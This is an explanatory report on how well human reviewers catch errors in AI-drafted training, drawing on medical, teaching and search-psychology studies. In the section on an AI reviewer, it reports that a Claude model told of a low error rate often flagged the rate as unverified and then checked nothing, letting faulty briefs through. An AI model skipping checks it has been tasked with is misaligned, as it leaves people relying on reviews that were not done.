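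If the label had the same effect in safety training, reviewers would be more likely to accept an AI draft's mistake when it made a rule too strict than when it made the rule too lax. That would be less dangerous than the reverse. But this is a guess, because a mark out of ten is very different from a safety rule, and the teachers in the experiment corrected over-generous marks less fully than harsh ones anyway.

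The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Rigissa Megalokonomou, one of the researchers, calls this "counterintuitive and concerning" in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, because such people often lead the adoption of AI in schools. The paper is more cautious, noting that the estimates for some of the groups overlap. An employer shouldn't choose older reviewers based on this finding.

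The teachers rated AI markers as less fair and less competent than human ones, yet they deferred to the AI's harsh marks. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This does not necessarily contradict Beck's finding about sceptics, because the two studies made different comparisons. Beck and colleagues compared sceptical people with enthusiastic ones, while Megalokonomou was describing teachers as a group, most of whom were somewhat sceptical. Among these teachers, those who thought more highly of the marker's ability tended to leave larger errors in place, which fits Beck's result.

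Each teacher in the Greek experiment marked only one imaginary exercise, and no student's grade depended on it. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss such visible errors are even less likely to catch subtle flaws in AI-written teaching material. That is plausible, though teachers have more reason to be careful when their own class will use the material.

### Educators vetting lessons and quizzes

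Many educators say they check AI material before their students see it. In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), many said they limited the risk of invented facts by using AI only for material they could review first. One said, "we always double check". Studies of what educators do in practice have mixed results, and they usually record what reviewers accepted or changed, which isn't enough to calculate the share of errors they caught.

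In the British tutoring trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 17 tutors sent 74.4% of LearnLM's drafts unchanged. A high approval rate can mean that the drafts were good or that the tutors weren't reading closely. A later review of the 926 messages that the tutors had edited or rewritten found five factual errors, but this count leaves out any errors in the 2,691 messages they had approved.

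The edits show that the tutors were reading the drafts. Many of the smallest edits removed an emoji. About 44% of all edits changed the pace of the conversation, often because the AI kept asking questions after the student had lost patience, and another 20% adjusted the tone. Experienced maths tutors would probably also have noticed a wrong number in a short message about school maths, but the trial didn't test this.

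Reviewers in some other studies clearly did reject inadequate drafts. In *LLMs in the Classroom* (2025), an instructor asked ChatGPT for an alternative to each of 32 quiz and exam questions and checked every candidate twice. The instructor eventually found an acceptable alternative for 24 questions, often after several attempts, but rejected every candidate for the other eight, so the review was meaningful.

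Even so, students averaged 74% on the approved AI questions and 83% on the instructor's own. The AI questions may have been harder, or some may have had flaws that got through two checks, but the scores don't show which.

University staff who reviewed AI-written questions for *Evaluating artificial intelligence-generated multiple-choice questions in clinical pathology* also found serious faults. One reviewer wrote that a question's answer was "totally incorrect as initially written". Another discarded a question because it didn't match newer guidelines and real practice. These faults match the wrong quiz key and the out-of-date rule in safety drafts, so subject-matter experts can catch errors of this kind. The comments don't show how many similar faults the reviewers missed.

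*Beyond Text* (2025) studied schoolteachers who used Anthropic's Claude to build interactive teaching material, and it describes some of them as "surprisingly uncritical" of the output. Claude rarely gave sources, which made checking harder. The facts in the material were accurate, although one animation showed dominoes falling without touching each other. The facts were already accurate in Claude's output, so the uncritical teachers' approval gave no extra protection.

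There is also evidence that people can teach better with AI than without it. *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in an American economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. Each student got feedback on two essays. For one, a teaching assistant wrote the feedback unaided. For the other, the teaching assistant saw AI suggestions and could adopt, edit or dismiss them. The software left the final feedback boxes empty, so teaching assistants had to decide what to put in them before sending anything.

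Students who got the AI-assisted feedback improved their essays more when revising, by about half a standard deviation, which is enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile. They did no better on a later test. The assistants said that the AI's suggestions helped them find errors in the essays that they had overlooked. They also said that the AI's own mistakes were easy to spot, but this is weak evidence because the doctors in Biro's experiment were confident too. The trial does show that reviewers with detailed marking criteria can turn imperfect AI suggestions into useful feedback.

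### Where review removed most of the errors

The strongest evidence that review works comes from dictated medical notes. Supporters of human review sometimes cite a fall in significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figure comes from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied notes that doctors had dictated in 2016. The software turned speech into text and was not generative AI. *For the record* (O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of software that writes up medical consultations, repeats the figure without saying how old it is.

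Zhou and colleagues studied 217 notes by 144 doctors at two American health organisations. Speech-recognition software drafted each note, a professional transcriptionist corrected it, and then the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared all three versions with their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care.

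| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one significant error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the software | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor signed | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The commonly quoted percentages are shares of notes with errors. The number of significant errors fell even more steeply, from 468 to 21. Transcriptionists cut the number by 91%, and doctors then cut the remainder by about half.

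This difference matters for training because the doctor's step resembles a typical sign-off. The transcriptionists were full-time checkers who could compare the text with the recording. The doctors knew the medicine and the patient, but they were busy and the document looked clean. Their review was still useful because it halved the remaining errors, although some of them probably read carefully and others barely looked. When transcriptionists couldn't make out a word, they left a blank with question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen of the signed notes still had these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant.

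Even people whose only task is to find errors miss some. Zhou and colleagues had two annotators independently check the same 33 notes against the correct transcripts. Together they found 329 errors, but only 171 were found by both. Most of the other 158 were small changes to ordinary words, but 32 involved clinical information.

Reviewers of AI drafts probably can't match the transcriptionists' 91%. Speech-recognition errors often turn a sentence into nonsense that any reader would notice, as when "follow up in 3 to 5 days" became "neck veins are evaluated" in one note. Generative AI's errors usually fit the sentences around them. Reviewers also have no recording to check a lockout procedure against. The best substitutes are the machine's manual and a mechanic who knows the machine, but reviewers can't compare either with the draft word by word.

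### How far the results carry over to workplace training

None of these studies had a safety manager or workplace trainer checking a course, so an employer has to judge which reviewers and tasks come closest to its own. Beck's participants were members of the public, and an experienced mechanic would surely catch more than 31% of the errors that depend on understanding lockout/tagout rules. But 31% may be about right for a course designer who has never worked on a machine, and in some companies that designer is the only reviewer. Biro's doctors were experts in what they were reading and still missed two-thirds of the errors, so expertise alone doesn't guarantee a good review.

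The two medical studies suggest that an expert who reads a draft once and signs it catches between a third and a half of the serious errors. This is a rough guess based on 20 doctors in a simulation and 217 notes from before generative AI, but it is a safer starting point than assuming that experts catch nearly everything.

Seeded errors can make the measured catch rate too high or too low, depending on whether they are easier or harder to spot than real ones. The choice of errors matters especially when there are only four. Biro's first error, a misspelled medicine, isn't typical of what a reviewer would meet today, because current AI models rarely misspell medicines.

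Errors were also much more common in the experiments than they are likely to be in a course. Four of the 18 replies to patients were faulty, as were four of the last seven emissions figures and all of the Greek students' marks. The share in the packaging-line module is under 5%. Biro and colleagues suggest that the attention of the doctors in their study may have slipped because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a reviewer who has read 40 correct statements in a row may do worse than those doctors.

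A course is also longer than a message, so there are more places for a reviewer to miss an error. Suppose a reviewer has a 91% chance of catching each of the ten errors in the packaging-line module, the same rate as the transcriptionists. If each catch is independent of the others, the chance of catching all ten is only about 39% (0.91¹⁰). A reviewer with a one-in-three chance of catching each error would almost never catch all ten, and would miss six or seven on average. In practice catches are not independent, because a careful reader finds more errors of every kind, but a reviewer still needs a very high catch rate to remove every error from a long course.

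Course reviewers have some advantages. They can put the draft aside and come back to it, because no student or patient is waiting for an answer. They can phone the machine's manufacturer, or take the procedure to the packaging line and walk through it. A company can have several people check one module, since hundreds of workers will use it. The experiments mostly tested one person working alone at a screen, so a well-organised employer could probably do better.

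These advantages help least with missing-content errors, which the experiments hardly tested. In the emissions and marking studies, every error was on the screen. O'Kane and colleagues note that reviewers may find omissions particularly hard to spot. Omissions also seem to be more common than inventions in AI-written medical notes. According to their review, the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the original conversation, and 1.47% of the sentences in the notes were made up, although a larger share of the inventions could cause major harm.

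The reply about the child with diabetic ketoacidosis is the most similar case to the missing air-pressure step. It gave generic advice about stomach viruses and didn't warn that the child needed urgent care. Fifteen of the 20 doctors didn't flag the omission.

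## Why do qualified reviewers approve drafts that are wrong?

Any primary care doctor has learned the signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, so ignorance probably doesn't explain why 15 of the 20 let the stomach-bug reply through. Psychologists studied this kind of failure long before generative AI, mostly in pilots, radiologists and baggage screeners. They explain it by how people divide their attention, what they expect to find and how they read. Some of these explanations have more support than others in newer research on AI, and the reviewer's employer often creates other causes.

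### Why people stop checking a machine that works

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking. Complacency is the related tendency to watch a machine less closely because it seems to be working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both and traced them to how people divide their attention. Someone with several things to do gives less attention to the task that a machine appears to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, that person has saved effort with no apparent harm and checks even less next time.

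A failure restores some of the reviewer's attention, but only if the reviewer notices it. A mechanic who overlooks the missing air-pressure step signs, sees nothing happen, and concludes that the drafts are fine, just as a mechanic who reviewed a perfect draft would.

Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and practice alone did not eliminate it. They also describe people who looked at information that would have exposed an error but didn't take it in. A reviewer can therefore look at the relevant page of the manual and still approve an incorrect procedure.

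The classic experiment is reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people steered a simulated aircraft on a PC and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. For some participants, the system detected a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were much worse than the others at noticing malfunctions the system had missed.

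The experiment compared constant reliability with changing reliability, and some of the constant systems were consistently poor, so the result does not prove that good performance makes people neglect a machine. AI drafts probably seem constant to a reviewer, since every module arrives with the same layout, tone and apparent quality. The effect also disappeared when watching for malfunctions was the participants' only task. A safety manager who reviews a module between phone calls is therefore more likely to miss an error than one who does nothing else for an hour.

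People who work with current AI tools describe the same habit. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), one person said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said that catching an AI citing an article that didn't exist "snapped me out of it". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, though its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) cites a randomised trial that found automation bias in doctors who used a language model for diagnosis.

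*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Similarly, a veteran mechanic might catch more wrong answers in an AI-drafted quiz key than a newcomer would, but still approve about half of them.

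However, people who accept an AI's wrong answer would sometimes have been wrong without it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 76 questions that an AI model had answered wrongly and with low confidence. Participants adopted its suggestion 61% of the time, but they scored no worse than people who had worked without it. The questions were so hard that even those who rejected the suggestion got only 29% right. Reviewers of AI drafts would probably miss some of the same errors in a colleague's draft.

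### Rare errors are easier to miss

In the packaging-line module, a reviewer reads about 21 correct statements for every wrong one. People searching for something rare tend to miss it. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) describe an earlier experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people looked for targets in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

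Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 30% of a set of cancers in their ordinary clinical work, but 12% of the same cancers in a batch where cancer was common. People miss very rare targets most often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a search game spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, and 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), the paper behind these figures, found a logarithmic relationship, in which each tenfold drop in frequency lowered the detection rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

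Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, searchers became much more willing to answer "nothing there", but their ability to tell a target from its surroundings didn't measurably change. The shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Expertise made no significant difference. If the same effect occurs in course review, a reviewer who would query an odd sentence about a valve in a draft with many errors would accept it in a draft with few.

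Haste may explain some of the misses. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, 20 people searched for tools among other objects. Those who could not change an answer missed 31% of the rare tools. Those who could correct their previous answer missed only 10%, no worse than for more common tools. Participants had often seen the rare tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. A reviewer who clicks "next" through 60 slides may make the same kind of mistake, but Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such mistakes explain errors by radiologists, who spend much longer on each image.

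Reviewers may also miss errors because they are bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and repeatedly asked them whether their minds were on the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the tendency to miss rare targets. A reviewer's mind has plenty of time to wander during a module of 200 statements, nearly all of them correct.

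It isn't clear how much of this applies to reading, because a reviewer has to understand a procedure rather than just spot a T. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when searchers got feedback after every answer, so the shift may be smaller in course reviewers, who rarely learn whether they were right. The same paper also cites studies with the opposite result, in which people sorting items one at a time without feedback began to count borderline items as bad when bad ones became rarer. A reviewer with a nearly faultless module might therefore start querying harmless sentences. In Beck's experiment with emissions figures, which is closer to course review, starting with three correct figures did no harm, though three is a short run.

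### Why a better model can lower the catch rate

If rare errors are harder to find, a better AI model may make its reviewers look worse. In an example with invented counts, an older model drafts the packaging-line module with six simple slips and four rule errors, which a reviewer must understand the rules to spot. A newer model makes one slip and three rule errors. With either model, the reviewer catches 82% of slips and 31% of rule errors, the same rates as Beck's participants.

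| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 10 | 4 |
| Errors caught, on average | 6.16 | 1.75 |
| Catch rate | 62% | 44% |
| Escaped errors, on average | 3.84 | 2.25 |

The reviewer is as careful as before, but the catch rate falls by 18 points because the newer model makes far fewer of the errors that are easy to find. If the reviewer also relaxes and catches only 25% of the errors, three escape, which is still fewer than with the older model. The module would be worse than the older model's only if the catch rate fell below 4%.

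This is good for a worker who takes one module. But if the factory uses the faster tool to publish five modules instead of one, reviewers miss about 11 errors across the five, and the counts don't show how dangerous each error is.

### How a finished draft steers its reader

Anchoring is the influence of a first number or answer on later judgements. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, describes an experiment in which German legal professionals rolled loaded dice before deciding on a prison sentence. Those who rolled higher numbers gave longer sentences. In another experiment, estate agents and students both gave valuations that shifted with a listing price the researchers had manipulated. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, but most of the agents denied it and credited their professional judgement.

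A complete draft can influence a reviewer more than a single number can, because it also determines which topics come up and in what order. Requarth points out that rejecting a bad suggestion is a different skill from noticing that one's view of the whole problem has shifted. A mechanic who receives a five-step procedure will check whether each step is right. The same mechanic, if asked how to make the machine safe, would have started from the machine and probably included the air pressure.

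Some recent experiments with AI fit this account. Requarth describes one in which people wrote essays on contentious issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved towards the views the suggestions favoured, most didn't notice, and warning them beforehand made no difference. The Greek teachers who stayed close to a wrong mark may have been anchored too. But these are matters of opinion or degree. A lockout step has a right answer in the manual, so the draft should have less influence on the reviewer once they look it up.

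Smooth prose may discourage reviewers from checking a draft's claims. With human authors, it is fairly reasonable to take good writing as a sign of good content, because people who are rushed or confused often write clumsily. A muddled paragraph shows the reviewer what to check. An AI draft has no muddled paragraphs, so an invented citation reads as well as the correct statement next to it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as plausible that fluent AI text makes automation bias worse, but none of the studies the review identified had tested this directly. The nearest evidence is from Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*. They paid 297 people with a background in computer science to edit summaries of research papers for submission to an imaginary conference. Some received the paper's published summary, and others received one written by GPT-4o, an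 OpenAI model from 2024.

Among participants who didn't know the source, those with AI text changed about 63 fewer characters than those with human text. People edited less when they found a summary more readable, and they were also more confident in the result. Participants with doctorates instead edited the AI text more heavily, which suggests that experience in a field offers some protection. However, the study measured how much people edited, not how many errors they caught. Lighter editing may have been the right choice, because expert judges accepted the edited AI summaries about as often as the human ones.

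### Noticing what isn't there

Omissions are harder to spot than false statements because the reviewer has to think of the missing item unprompted and then notice that the text never mentioned it. Experience can make omissions easier to miss. A mechanic who has bled the cylinders hundreds of times may read "close the supply valve" and mentally fill in the steps that follow, which a new worker wouldn't know.

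There is little direct evidence on how people miss omissions in text, but studies of mammogram software offer a parallel. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss research by Alberdi and colleagues on software that marks suspicious areas. When the software failed to mark a cancer, people who used it were more likely to miss the cancer than people who worked without it. They seem to have taken the absence of a mark to mean that there was no cancer. In a similar study that Requarth mentions, the six most skilled of 50 mammogram readers got worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the software.

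A slide headed "Hazards on this machine" could have the same effect. If it lists three hazards, the reviewer checks those three and may never ask whether there is a fourth.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a test in which AI systems looked for 100 errors that researchers had planted in ten papers. Like human reviewers, all the systems struggled with errors of omission. This suggests that omissions are inherently hard to detect from the text alone, and that tiredness and inattention only partly explain why human reviewers miss them.

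### What the employer adds

Employers can make all of this worse. There is less evidence for this than there is about attention, and much of the argument is based on how such jobs work.

The people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* adjusted their checking to the stakes and the time available. This is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly, but a deadline distorts that judgement. A query about air pressure delays Monday's start, which everyone sees immediately, while the accident it prevents might have happened a year later to someone the reviewer has never met.

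Employers also ask people to review material outside their field, often because the right expert is busy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when the output is harder to check. Both findings apply to a course designer who has to approve a lockout procedure alone. Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make up for a lack of subject expertise. In a study that Requarth cites, people with higher AI literacy were more confident about the test questions they had answered with ChatGPT, but less accurate in judging how well they had done.

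Lack of authority can wear down even a good reviewer. The mechanic whose comment about the missing step was marked "resolved" without a correction will probably try again with the next module. After the fourth or fifth time, careful reading seems like wasted effort, and the mechanic starts signing without it. From outside this looks like complacency, but more vigilance training wouldn't fix it.

Extra signatures may protect workers less than they appear to. Suppose the designer, the mechanic and the company's lawyer all sign the module, and each has a one-in-three chance of noticing that the air-pressure step is missing. If they all read the whole draft independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 70% (1 − (2/3)³). If the designer and the lawyer leave the valve instructions to the mechanic, the chance falls to one in three, even though all three have signed. Parasuraman and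 Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so even reviewers who read the same pages may miss the same errors.

Sometimes the employer mainly wants the reviewer's signature, because the learning management system won't publish the training without it or an auditor may ask to see it. A reviewer who knows nobody will ask about the checking has little reason to spend long on it.

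Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, use "abuse" to mean automating a task without due regard for how it affects the people involved, who are left with whatever work the machine doesn't do. For example, a factory buys a drafting tool to save three weeks and gives the mechanic half an hour at the end to review the draft, because the manager planned the drafting and fitted the review into whatever time remained.

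### The moral crumple zone

If a worker later loses a hand in the machine, the approval record identifies the reviewer as the person who approved the training. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it, and this protects the system and the organisation behind it. She argues, for example, that the operators in the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the pilots in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 took much of the blame for failures that also came from the design of the controls and automation.

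The packaging-line mechanic could easily end up in the same position. Other people chose the AI system, wrote the prompt, left the pneumatic diagram out of the source folder and set the Monday deadline, but the mechanic's name appears under "approved by". A company that blames the mechanic's carelessness will probably replace the mechanic or remind reviewers to read drafts properly, and the next reviewer will still have only half an hour to check a draft.

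This idea does not excuse every reviewer. A safety manager who had the manual, enough time to check the draft and the power to reject it, but signed it unread, did have control and deserves a share of the blame. Before deciding whether a reviewer was careless or just the person closest to the mistake, an employer would have to look at what that reviewer could realistically have done.

### How far safety professionals trust AI

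Two 2026 surveys of safety professionals' attitudes to AI came from software vendors. VelocityEHS, which sells workplace-safety software, surveyed 1,008 professionals in March. According to Canadian Occupational Safety's *AI wins safety leaders' trust as returns lag behind adoption*, 70% said they trusted AI-generated insights to inform their safety decisions, but only 34% reported a measurable return on investment. The company's chief executive, Matt Airhart, welcomed the result because "you obviously need the trust before you can get the adoption". That explains why a seller would value trust, but it doesn't show whether the insights are right.

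Wolters Kluwer Enablon, a competing software business, conducted the other survey with the National Safety Council, an American non-profit. In Wolters Kluwer's *Workplace safety leaders are adopting AI, but warn guardrails are needed* (2026), 90% of 1,053 respondents had at least one concern about AI, and 65% named overreliance as a key risk.

The two results are compatible, since someone can trust a tool and also worry that other people trust it too much. Neither survey asked specifically about training drafts or measured what people do when a draft is wrong. The Greek teachers' stated attitudes were a poor guide to how they handled wrong drafts, so the 65% who worry about overreliance may be no less likely to overrely than the rest.

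### When distrust does the damage

Some reviewers make the opposite mistake and reject AI text that is correct. Parasuraman and Riley call the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Psychologists also use the term "algorithm aversion" for a preference for human judgement even when the machine's is as good or better. Hazra and colleagues cite experiments by Fiedler and Döpke with German theses, in which evaluators favoured texts labelled as human-written over identical texts labelled as AI-written, even when the labels were false.

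Sceptical reviewers can put errors into a sound module. Beck's sceptics rejected more of the correct figures. In the packaging-line example, the expert who "corrected" the colour of the locks may have trusted an old memory over the draft simply because a machine wrote it. Reviewers who dismiss AI suggestions also miss the good ones. When the model in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* was right, its help raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points.

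Still, the sceptics in Beck's experiment were more accurate overall, so moderate distrust seems to do more good than harm. People also aren't always hostile to text labelled as AI-written. In a study by Hazra and colleagues, participants who were told that an AI had written their summary edited it slightly less than those who didn't know, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Rejecting a draft outright does more harm. A supervisor who throws out the packaging-line module because an AI wrote it loses 191 correct statements along with the nine wrong ones. The line still starts on Monday, and the workers may have to learn the job from a procedure the factory wrote in 2019 for a different machine.

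## How much time does a real review take, and does AI still save any?

A supervisor can approve or reject the packaging-line module in a few seconds, but finding out which it deserves takes hours. An employer has to subtract those hours from the time the AI saved on writing. Researchers have rarely timed this kind of review for workplace courses, so this section uses a simple model to roughly estimate how much checking a draft needs, and studies of doctors, teachers and exam writers to show how much of the saving is left in practice.

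### A simple model of checking time

This model is an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose a draft contains n checkable statements, and a share q of them is wrong. A reviewer who spends t minutes on each statement finds any given error with probability 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures how quickly the reviewer finds errors. With k = 1, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding an error in the first minute, the same chance in the second minute if the first fails, and so on. The average number of errors the reviewer misses is n·q·e^(−kt).

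For the packaging-line module, n = 200 and q = 5%, which gives ten errors. (This treats the missing air-pressure step as if it were one of the 200 statements.)

| Time on each statement | Whole review | Escaped errors, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 30 minutes | 8.6 |
| 30 seconds | 100 minutes | 6.1 |
| 1 minute | 200 minutes | 3.7 |
| 2 minutes | 400 minutes | 1.4 |
| 4 minutes | 800 minutes | 0.2 |

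A reviewer removes about four errors in the first 100 minutes. After 400 minutes, they remove only about half an error in the next 100, so at some point the reviewer should stop.

Where to stop depends on what errors cost. Let c be the cost of a minute of the reviewer's time and L the cost of an escaped error. The review and the errors it misses together cost c·n·t + L·n·q·e^(−kt). This total is lowest when one more minute on a statement costs exactly as much as the harm it is likely to prevent, or c = L·q·k·e^(−kt). Solving for t gives the best checking time:

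t* = ln(qLk/c)/k

If qLk is smaller than c, even the first minute costs more than it saves, and the best time is zero.

Review time and the harm from an escaped error are easiest to compare in minutes of staff time, so c = 1. If an escaped error takes 1,000 minutes to put right, the reviewer should spend ln(50), or 3.9 minutes, on each statement, which makes 13 hours for the module. If the harm is equivalent to 1,000 hours of staff time, because somebody gets hurt, the best time rises to 8.0 minutes a statement, or 27 hours in all. Checking time therefore only doubles when an error is 60 times as harmful. By the same formula, a reviewer who stops after half a minute on each statement is acting as if an escaped error would take just 33 minutes to put right.

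A run of good drafts might lead a reviewer to believe that errors are ten times rarer than they are. Putting q/10 into the formula gives t* − ln(10)/k, so the reviewer stops 2.3 minutes too early on each statement. If each missed error wastes 1,000 minutes, stopping early saves nearly eight hours of checking, but two errors escape on average instead of 0.2, and the extra ones waste 30 hours. The opposite mistake wastes much less time. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are spends nearly eight extra hours checking and prevents errors that would have wasted three hours.

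The model's weakest assumption is that k is the same for every error. A reviewer can find a misspelt word in seconds, but one who doesn't understand lockout rules could study the faulty quiz key all afternoon without seeing the mistake. The missing step is hard to find because there is no statement to check. For these last two errors, k is close to zero, so more reading time achieves almost nothing. The model also ignores fatigue, since reviewers read less carefully in the thirteenth hour than in the first.

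### The same idea, tested on an AI reviewer

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses nearly the same model. The title refers to the efficiency engineer Frank Gilbreth, who saved 44 seconds by shaving with two razors but then lost two minutes bandaging his throat. Lijo assumes that a draft has at most one serious error. κ is the average time needed to find an existing error, which is 1/k in the model above. The model also includes the time needed to repair an error once it is found. If κ is five minutes, a repair takes ten minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours, checking saves time on average only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain a serious error.

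Above that threshold, Lijo's formula gives a surprising result. A reviewer who knows the true error rate and checks for the best length of time lets through the same share of faulty drafts however good the AI is. The packaging-line model behaves in the same way. With the best checking time, the number of escaped errors is n·c/(L·k), and q has dropped out. If each escaped error costs 1,000 minutes, 0.2 errors escape on average whether the draft contained ten or 40. So a better AI model saves this reviewer time but doesn't make the approved module any safer, unless errors become so rare that checking stops being worthwhile. (The earlier example, in which a better model left fewer escaped errors, assumed that the reviewer went on working just as hard.)

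An employer who wants to stop checking needs proof that errors are that rare. Lijo calculates that showing an error rate below 0.85% with 95% confidence would take 352 consecutive audited drafts without a fault. Few factories will ever produce that many modules of one kind.

Lijo tested some of these predictions on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, checked short AI-written briefs that each gave nine figures from companies' accounts. Lijo had planted one wrong figure in some of the briefs. Each look-up let the reviewer see one line of a company's accounts. It caught none of the defective briefs with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine.

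The first look-up was therefore the most valuable, as the model predicts, but the curve fits only loosely. With Lijo's own estimate of κ, the formula gives about 62% for three look-ups instead of 48%. Nine look-ups also covered every figure in the brief, so the reviewer could finish the search, whereas a mechanic looking for a missing step never knows that the search is complete.

Lijo then changed the error rate given to the reviewer. The reviewer's instructions counted each look-up as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. When 30% of the drafts were faulty and the reviewer had the correct rate, no wrong figure got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% were faulty, it made about seven fewer look-ups per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under the instructions' time values, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for missed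 errors. Warning the reviewer that the 3% rate was unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

The AI reviewer corrected the brief whenever it looked at a line that exposed the error, which people do less reliably. It also had exact prices in its instructions, which a mechanic would not have, and it mostly checked either every line or none, switching near the break-even point. The test shows that the model describes one possible reviewer. The warning about underestimating the error rate probably applies to human reviewers too, but no one has yet measured how much.

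### What review time does to the headline savings

Review time limits how much AI can save, even if every draft is perfect. Lijo illustrates this with GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to assess somebody else's attempt. GPT-5, a model from 2025, produced a draft in about four and a half minutes. OpenAI's announcement described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster" than experts, but that compares only the time spent producing the work. If an expert reviews every draft, the whole job goes at most 3.6 times as fast. If the expert also has to redo every draft that isn't better than their own work, it goes only 1.12 times as fast. Newer models should do better than the lower figure, but they can't beat the upper one by much unless reviewing gets quicker.

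A measured time saving can also include time people saved by not checking. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some advice on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes but raised the share of wrong answers by 24.5 percentage points, so it was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix (11.5 ÷ 0.245).

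An employer could do the same calculation for its training courses. It would need to know how many errors remain in courses written with and without AI, and very few employers know this.

### Replies to patients: quicker to write, slower to read

The best timings of people reviewing AI drafts come from studies of doctors answering patients' messages, the same task in which the doctors in Biro's study missed two-thirds of the errors. Most of these timing studies found that the drafts saved little or no time.

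*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) used computer logs to follow 75 health workers at New York University for ten months. Replies that started from an AI draft took 6.76% less time, or about 20 seconds each according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. Staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, presumably the good ones, so the average draft would have saved less. The software wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The researchers estimated that reading both the draft and the patient's message took 135% longer than reading the message alone. Staff who read drafts without using them could easily lose the 20 seconds they had saved on another reply.

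A Dutch hospital study found the same trade-off and no overall time saving. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025) timed 919 replies by 100 clinicians. Those who kept a reasonable part of the AI draft typically spent 53 seconds reading before they began and 74 seconds writing, compared with 34 and 88 seconds for those who started from a blank page. The total times were 153 and 157 seconds, which is no real difference. The replies based on drafts were longer, at 54 words instead of 34, so patients may have benefited.

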